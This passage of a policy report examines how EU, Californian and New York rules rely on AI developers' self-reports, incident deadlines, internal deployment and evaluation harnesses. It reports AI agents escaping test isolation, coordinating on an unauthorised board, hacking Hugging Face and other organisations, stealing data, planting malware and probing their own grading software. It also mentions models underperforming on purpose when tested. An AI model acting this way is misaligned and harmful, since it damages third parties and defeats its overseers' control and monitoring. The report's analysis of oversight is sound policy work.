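| The testers brought out the model's best performance | nobody conclusively, though a second team can try to do better |
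| The remaining risk is acceptable | nobody, because it is a judgement |

The statements that matter most to a regulator, at the bottom of the table, are also the hardest to check. Legal powers to obtain records can partly address this. A company risks little by making a false claim about switched-off safeguards if nobody can demand the records, but it takes a significant risk if the AI Office can. These powers therefore make published claims more informative, even when officials rarely use them.

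### How complete are the reports?

Readers can check a developer's claim only if the report describes the test well enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a report should state, among other things, the number of questions, the grading method, the model version and the scores of human experts.

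For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report fully met, partly met or missed each criterion. They settled disagreements as a group, occasionally by majority vote, and gave the companies a chance to object. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met the criterion. For another eight, at least one report partly met it but none fully did. No report even partly met the remaining seven.

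Individual tests were documented less fully than this combined total suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. These were also comparatively good reports, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot, since some others had released no report or too little to assess.

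One omission in OpenAI's o3 report changed what a reader would conclude about the model's ability in virology. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable than o1. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which a model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI reported accurate numbers and named the format it used, but it didn't warn readers that the easier version might not show the difference between the models.

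Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. This result is more alarming than an improvement over earlier Gemini models. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but officials can learn more from even a rough comparison with humans than from a ranking of Google's own products.

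None of the three reports contained an example question from any of its tests. In the Claude report, for instance, Anthropic gave a result for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but a reader can't tell whether the questions ask for textbook facts or for the planning that an attacker would find hard. None of the reports fully described the elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing budget used to bring out the model's best performance) or specified what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

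The European code addresses two of these three gaps. The random samples show officials what the questions look like, and the section on when the company's reasoning would fail comes close to the missing statement about contrary evidence. The AI Office should therefore be able to judge a test better than the public can, if companies follow the code and the office has people who can read the samples. Californian officials have no equivalent right to this material.

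Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and one kind of test, and they applied a standard they had helped to write. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. Even so, the companies could easily have included some of the missing details, such as the number of questions in a test. Secrecy can't explain those omissions, and inattention seems more likely.

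#### Transparency across the industry

The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, covers more companies and subjects in less depth. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of whether they disclose how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

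The fall is partly due to changes in the 2025 edition, which had new indicators and included companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The fall therefore doesn't show that the same companies became 18 points more secretive. The gap between IBM and the others is more informative because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose main product is a leading model.

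The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company that published a full account of a poor test would get credit for it.

#### Silence about training data

The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data is a rare chance to see whether failing to disclose counts against a company in practice. The duty applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed five published summaries for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Four passed, including one for the Swiss open-source model Apertus, which received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The same month, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were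 hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

This is roughly what one would expect from partial unravelling. The developers with the least to hide published, and the largest companies didn't. Not publishing did the largest companies little visible harm, because customers don't choose a chatbot by its data summary. An honest summary, however, could help copyright holders who are suing the company. Developers also had an excuse for some older models, because models from before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that if small teams could write the summary, well-funded companies could have too. The large companies evidently lacked the incentive, which is an argument for enforcement.

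### A warning from banking

Regulators have relied on companies' own measurements of risk before. After the international Basel II agreement, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed to protect against bad loans. Loans that the models rated safer required less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, much as an AI regulator might review a developer's testing methods.

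Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the outcome in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022). German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the older fixed rules. This let the economists compare similar loans within one bank, and in many cases loans by different banks to the same company.

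In the 2016 version of the paper, the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the banks' own models had lower capital requirements than the other loans, but defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their staff knew the loans were riskier than the banks reported to the supervisor. In the published version, under-reporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

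The study is good evidence that approving a company's method doesn't ensure honest results. It also suggests that officials should compare what a company reports with what it does. For example, a regulator would have reason to question an AI developer that reports a model is harmless but lets only a few vetted employees use it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A bank's estimate went straight into a formula, so each small understatement saved money. AI developers pay no fee that rises with a model's score on a biology test, so they are probably less tempted to understate their results, except near a threshold where they would have to delay a release or add expensive safeguards. But understatement is much harder to detect in AI. Thousands of borrowers either repay or default within a few years, so the economists could compare actual defaults with the predictions. A developer's claim that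 its model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe may go untested for years, and the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the claim was right. A developer can also be badly wrong about a new model in good faith, whereas banks had years of data on defaults.

### The AI Office starts asking

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information within the month. It sent them under Article 91, which lets it demand the documents that providers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply, and the deadline.

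The office most likely sent the requests on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of such models, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, published the following weekend.

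Accounts also differ on which companies had to answer which questions. In an interview with Euractiv, Virkkunen described two sets of questions, one on safety and security for some developers of the most advanced models, and one on copyright and training data for the larger group of more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia without separating the two sets. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) does the same, and cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Virkkunen's account is more detailed and probably right. It also fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

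The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen explained that the office had already been in close contact with some of them for months.

The safety questions dealt mainly with the companies' practices. Virkkunen asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers can show whether a company has a sensible procedure, but the office would need test results or an evaluation of its own to determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

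A company that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission would probably repeat an unanswered request before imposing a fine. A request is an early step in an investigation and doesn't imply that the company has broken the law.

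The companies replied to the safety questions, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports of incidents but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

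Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The threat of a fine can make a company hand over what it knows, and perhaps search its records more thoroughly, but the company can't report an event that its monitoring missed.

Several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example about compute and evaluation results. The German banks are a good reason to take this concern seriously, because their supervisor also depended on numbers it couldn't easily reproduce.

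### Why a self-written document can still be useful

A developer's report can be useful to regulators even if it is self-serving, because a company that has stated in writing which tests it ran, on which version of a model and with what result, can't easily give a different account after something goes wrong. Investigators can compare the statement with the company's internal records, and an employee who knows it is false can report a specific false claim to the authorities. Signatories of the European code have to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release, so they can't quietly replace an embarrassing one.

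Liability gives developers a reason to make accurate disclosures. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which could be fined up to $600 million in Europe for giving the AI Office a misleading answer. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost a company found to have lied about safety much more than the Californian penalty, though this is hard to predict.

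Liability for false statements deters only claims specific enough to be false. California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is fair, because companies would otherwise be afraid to publish uncertain estimates, but it also means that a company risks little by writing that it considers its safeguards appropriate. Lawyers who review reports before publication will tend to prefer such statements, so liability can make reports vaguer as well as more honest.

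Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what a report must contain. Anthropic already publishes a threshold for many of its individual tests, and OpenAI's safety policy refers to "indicative thresholds" that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publicly state in advance what combination of results would make them raise their estimate of the risk. Companies could still change their minds as they learned more, but a company that released a model exceeding its stated score without further safeguards would have to explain why.

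## Do regulators hear about incidents and internal use in time?

A model report describes a model at about the time of its release. Regulators also need to hear about accidents, which can happen long before a release, and about models that a company uses only in-house and may never release. The EU, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents, and the two states also ask for regular summaries of the risks from in-house use.

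### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't define "incident" itself, as the European Commission (2025) pointed out in draft guidelines.

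The Code of Practice published by the European Commission specifies, in days, what counts as "undue delay" for its signatories. The American states set their own deadlines.

| Rules | Kind of incident | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
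| EU code | death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California SB 53 | critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
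| Both states | critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |

Under the code, a company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company doesn't have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

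The five-day category is the most relevant to the events of 2026, but it may be the easiest to dispute. Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions override any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that caused no serious harm to people or property wasn't a serious incident. That argument would probably fail if the intruder had taken personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

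The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

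New York has copied these definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), but its reporting deadline is stricter. A Californian company could say that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its lawyers had finished investigating. A company in New York will have 72 hours from when it knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

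California and New York both impose the reporting duty on every frontier developer, but their penalty clauses cover only large ones. The maximum penalty for a first failure to report is the same in both states, but New York's rises to $3 million for later violations.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

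Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield are campaigning for licensed outside verifiers, so they have a reason to stress such failures, but their account rests on Anthropic's own admission.

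Two more cases became known in September. Australia's government learned on the 10th that a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed twelve weeks earlier. Google confirmed an incident from May.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Authority or victim told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | late July, on reviewing old records | – | 30 July |
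| Google | May | – | – | September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September (government) | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | the victim detected it | 16 July by the victim; OpenAI's role days later |

The second column of dates matters most for judging a company's conduct. The twelve weeks in the Medicare case could mean that nobody noticed the access, or that somebody noticed early and told the government late. These two possibilities call for quite different responses. Developers are not explicitly asked for the date they noticed an incident under any of the three sets of rules. They are asked for the date of the incident on the Californian and New York forms, and for its start and end dates under the European code. An official will have to ask separately to find out whether a report was on time.

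The incident rules also don't require the developer to tell the victim. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require this, but a foreign agency that hasn't noticed an intruder in its systems can't count on hearing about a report made to California or EU authorities.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, but California did not consider it reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

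Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the two categories that require death or injury don't apply. The loss at Hugging Face was presumably far below the $1 billion that would count as catastrophic. The law mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control only as possible causes of harm on that scale.

The remaining category is the fourth, deception of the developer. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated anyway, which arguably subverted OpenAI's controls. They were being evaluated at the time, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. It is debatable whether the agents' conduct was "deceptive" and whether it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois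 and found it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any of them. Snow's answer is a reasonable reading of the statute, though a cautious company could have reported the breach under the fourth category.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, had a wider definition of a safety incident, which included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, according to National Law Review. The escape from OpenAI's test environment seems much closer to that. A later amendment replaced this definition with California's. California's governor had also vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, considers the omission a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

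The narrow definition sets the reporting threshold so high that officials would mostly hear about disasters, which they would learn of anyway. The events that could warn them of a disaster fall below the threshold. A narrow definition can still be defended, because an office that receives a report for every odd thing an agent does in a test will soon stop reading the reports carefully.

In Europe, the attack looks more like a reportable event, because the code lists cyberattacks and at least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in public use. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. Even so, Virkkunen acknowledged in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

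### Monitoring sets the limit

Every deadline in these laws starts when the developer learns of the event it must report. The regulator's delay is therefore the time the developer takes to notice the event plus the time it is allowed for reporting. In 2026, noticing sometimes took much longer than the time allowed for reporting.

Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and the company noticed it in the second half of July, more than eleven weeks later even if the breach took place on the last day of April. New York's deadline, which is twelve days shorter than California's, would have made little difference. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the attack a week after it ended. A five-day period starting on 20 July would have ended on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face told the public about the breach.

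Detection also depended on luck. Hugging Face happened to notice the intrusion, and Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, a breakout by OpenAI's agents had been going on for months before the attack.

A deadline that starts with discovery also discourages developers from looking for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely will find and have to report more incidents than one that hardly looks, and the deadline never starts for incidents a company doesn't discover. This resembles the earlier problem of developers avoiding worrying tests, and the remedy is similar, which is to require companies to look.

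Under the European code, signatories should search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and make it easy for users and other businesses to report them. These are sensible ways to learn about a product in public use, but they help little with a test environment that nobody outside the company can see.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked California to close this gap, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would probably do more than any shorter deadline, but as worded it might miss a case in which a model planted malicious software and took no confidential information. It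 would also not cover models that have finished testing and are in use inside the company.

Monitoring also has to leave records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider finds out. Providers should therefore keep track of relevant information before an incident happens. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report.

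#### What investigators could reconstruct

The Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators can learn from good records after an incident. On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

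METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software that scored them worked, rather than to steal the test answers, as press reports had said. This matters to officials because an agent that investigates its own grading may cause trouble in many tests that have no answer key to steal.

The message counts are more certain than the motive, because anyone with the logs can check the counts, while the motive has to be inferred from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour. Both depended on records that OpenAI had kept and was willing to share. METR's findings came 16 days after Snow told the hearing that the attack fell below the threshold. A report under SB 53 would not have supplied those findings, because California's incident form asks only for a "short and plain statement" of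 what happened.

### Models that never leave the company

*Internal deployment* means that a company uses a model within its own organisation, whether or not it also releases the model publicly. Such a model can be riskier than the public version. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. A customer's chatbot cannot do these things. OpenAI and Anthropic also want their models to help build the next generation of models, so a fault in an internal model could affect later products.

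Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the law treats internal deployment. The scope of the rules is often unclear, assessments describe the model at a single moment although it keeps changing, and internal use produces none of the outside signals that alert regulators to problems with a product.

#### Scope

California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally needs no public transparency report. But a large developer must still give the state its confidential summaries, and its published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use.

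In the framework, developers must describe how they review a model's risks and safeguards before they release it or "use it extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use or the importance of the work, and a company can choose the measure that suits it. Suppose 500 employees use a new model to draft emails, while five engineers let it rewrite the software that trains its successor. The first use is more extensive by headcount, but the second is plainly the one a regulator would care about.

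In both statutes, the word "extensive" appears only in this one item, and the duties to manage internal risks and to send summaries refer simply to "internal use". Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the word's role when they call "extensive" use the threshold that triggers the regulatory obligations. The ambiguity of "extensive" affects when a company has to stop and review a model, but it doesn't excuse the company from sending the summaries.

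The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most working internal models would qualify this way. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but under it, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That last provision supports Kwon and Casper's reading, but a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the courts have not settled the question.

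#### A moving target

A company can change an internal model whenever it likes, because no customers depend on a stable version. Suppose it trains a model on the company's code every week, and each round lets the model complete another two per cent of the company's programming tasks without help. No single round looks important, but over the thirteen weeks between two quarterly summaries, the share rises by 26 percentage points.

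Signatories of the European code have to update their model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier justification no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools. This rule suits a changing model better than a fixed date, but the company decides whether it has such grounds. The American states combine regular deadlines with triggers that the company writes itself. California lets a developer replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule", whereas New York's office has to agree to any change.

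#### No outside signals

Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. AI regulators receive documents instead. In California and New York, the documents for an internal model are summaries of the company's assessments, without the underlying results. In Europe, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, because the detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market. The office can demand more information, but only if it knows what to ask for.

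The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, because outsiders could see signs of an internal test when it damaged somebody else's systems. This offers little reassurance, since only the harm revealed the test, and Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not whose agents were behind it.

The public will not see most of what the states receive. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws because these documents could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office will do so from January 2028. The reporting laws cover so few companies that the offices may struggle to say much without identifying one.

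### Employees as a second channel

A company's employees can know about an internal model, or an incident that management has decided not to report, when nobody outside the company does. Legislators have tried to protect employees who speak up, but some laws protect them better than others.

SB 53 gives strong protection against retaliation to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If a punished employee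 shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover rather few employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains test servers could be the first to see an agent escape, yet may not count as "responsible" for the risk of such incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation. But if the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable, not reporting it didn't violate the reporting duty, and the engineer would need some other violation to report. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies'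 incident reports.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although the version first signed protected employees. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report illegal conduct or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

In the EU, signatories of the code must include protections for whistleblowers in their own governance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For the AI Office's three reporting channels, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains who can use each:

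| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors | yes | suspected violations by providers of general-purpose models, and by others whom the office supervises |
| Downstream complaints channel | businesses that build on a provider's model | no | breaches of Articles 53 to 55, with reasons and evidence where possible |
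| Complaints tool | any person or organisation | no | AI systems under the office's authority, but not the duties of model providers |

Only the whistleblower tool is likely to reveal much about internal models. Businesses that build on a model can report bad documentation or a fault in the released version, but they don't see what the provider runs in-house. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, so members of the public can't use it to flag an incident they suspect a provider hasn't reported. Officials can ask an anonymous whistleblower follow-up questions through the whistleblower tool's secure inbox, which helps because a first tip is often too vague to act on. An engineer in San Francisco may still hesitate to use it, because European protection against retaliation is hard to enforce against an American employer.

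Employees, like their companies, can't report a breach that nobody noticed. No employee's tip revealed Anthropic's three breaches in the months before the company checked its records. But employees can report that nobody is checking. For example, they can tell a regulator if their company runs hundreds of agents without reading the logs, which no incident report would mention.

It is too early to judge how well the protections work. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor Anthropic's breaches were revealed by a whistleblower. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027, which should give a first indication of whether anyone is using the law.

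## How accurately do tests measure what a model can do?

Developers' reports and most of the checks a regulator could make rely on *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation usually produces a single figure, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed. That figure depends on both the model and the choices of the people who designed and ran the test. In September 2026, the same model scored either 63% or almost 100%, depending on one such choice.

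### From a risk to a score

To find out whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks, evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would start with a risk model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and which obstacle the AI could remove for them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends fitting the test to that description. For example, if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the test should use prompts that an inexperienced person would write.

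The evaluators then need tasks. Hacking tests are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Software can score these automatically by checking whether the model found the text.

Next, the evaluators build a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and limit how much computation each attempt may use. They adjust prompts and settings to get the model's best performance, and may also train it further or get around its safeguards. AISI does this tuning on separate practice tasks, because a harness tuned on the test tasks would make the model look more capable than it is.

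METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives each model six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in total, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software and human reviewers then look for cheating, and staff check whether the model ran out of budget. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Someone must then infer from the scores what the model could do outside the test.

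| Step | What the evaluators decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk | which harm to look for, and who might cause it | the real danger is one that nobody considered |
| Write tasks | which tasks represent the risk | the tasks are too tidy, or the model saw them in training |
| Build the harness | tools, memory and instructions | the model lacks something it would have in real use |
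| Set the budget | when to stop an attempt | the attempt ends before the model finishes |
| Run | how many attempts to make | luck, or a fault in the test software |
| Score | what counts as success | correct answers fail, or cheating passes |
| Infer | what the score means elsewhere | the result doesn't carry over to real systems |

Tests underestimate what a model can do when the harness is poor or the budget is small, and overestimate it when answers have leaked or the scoring is lax.

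### Why a failure proves less than a success

CFG's example of lying showed that tests can prove an ability more easily than its absence. Another reason for this, with skills such as hacking, is that a model may fail only because the evaluators didn't find the right way to bring the skill out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be higher by an unknown amount.

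One example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker write data into memory where it doesn't belong. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. A later project gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. An official who relied on the original figure would have thought the model nearly useless to a hacker.

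According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything a model can do, and more thorough testing of the current kind won't give them one. A model could also fail on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. For misuse by people, though, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training, but they lose them if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes the weights.

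This lower bar seems more useful to a regulator than the search for an absolute limit. A competent team can probably get more help from a model than an amateur criminal can, so if the team fails to get dangerous help, that is some evidence that amateurs would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service with more money and time.

The lower-bound rule holds only if the success is genuine. A model that memorised the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring may pass without having the ability being tested. Even a genuine result covers only tasks like those in the test, which real break-ins may not resemble.

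In their safety frameworks, developers often allow for error by assuming that a model will show some weaker warning ability before a dangerous one appears, which would leave time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability could appear before the next scheduled test, or at the same time as the warning ability. More frequent tests would help with the first problem but not the second.

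### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results for OpenAI's leading model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day.

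The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher one comes from a "provider adapter" harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to make room for new material. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

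| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures compare the best result from each harness, and those results came at different effort levels. When both harnesses are set to "high", the gap is wider, at 45 percentage points. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort level than without the adapter at the highest. The adapter runs also cost less at every level.

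OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. OpenAI's engineers looked at attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost the record of its own moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

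ARC Prize now reports both figures, because the standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. The adapter figure is probably more useful to an official assessing how dangerous a model is, since paying customers can use the same features. The standard figure is better for ranking models. Comparing one model's adapter figure with another's standard figure is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it, which made the improvement between models look much larger than a like-for-like comparison would.

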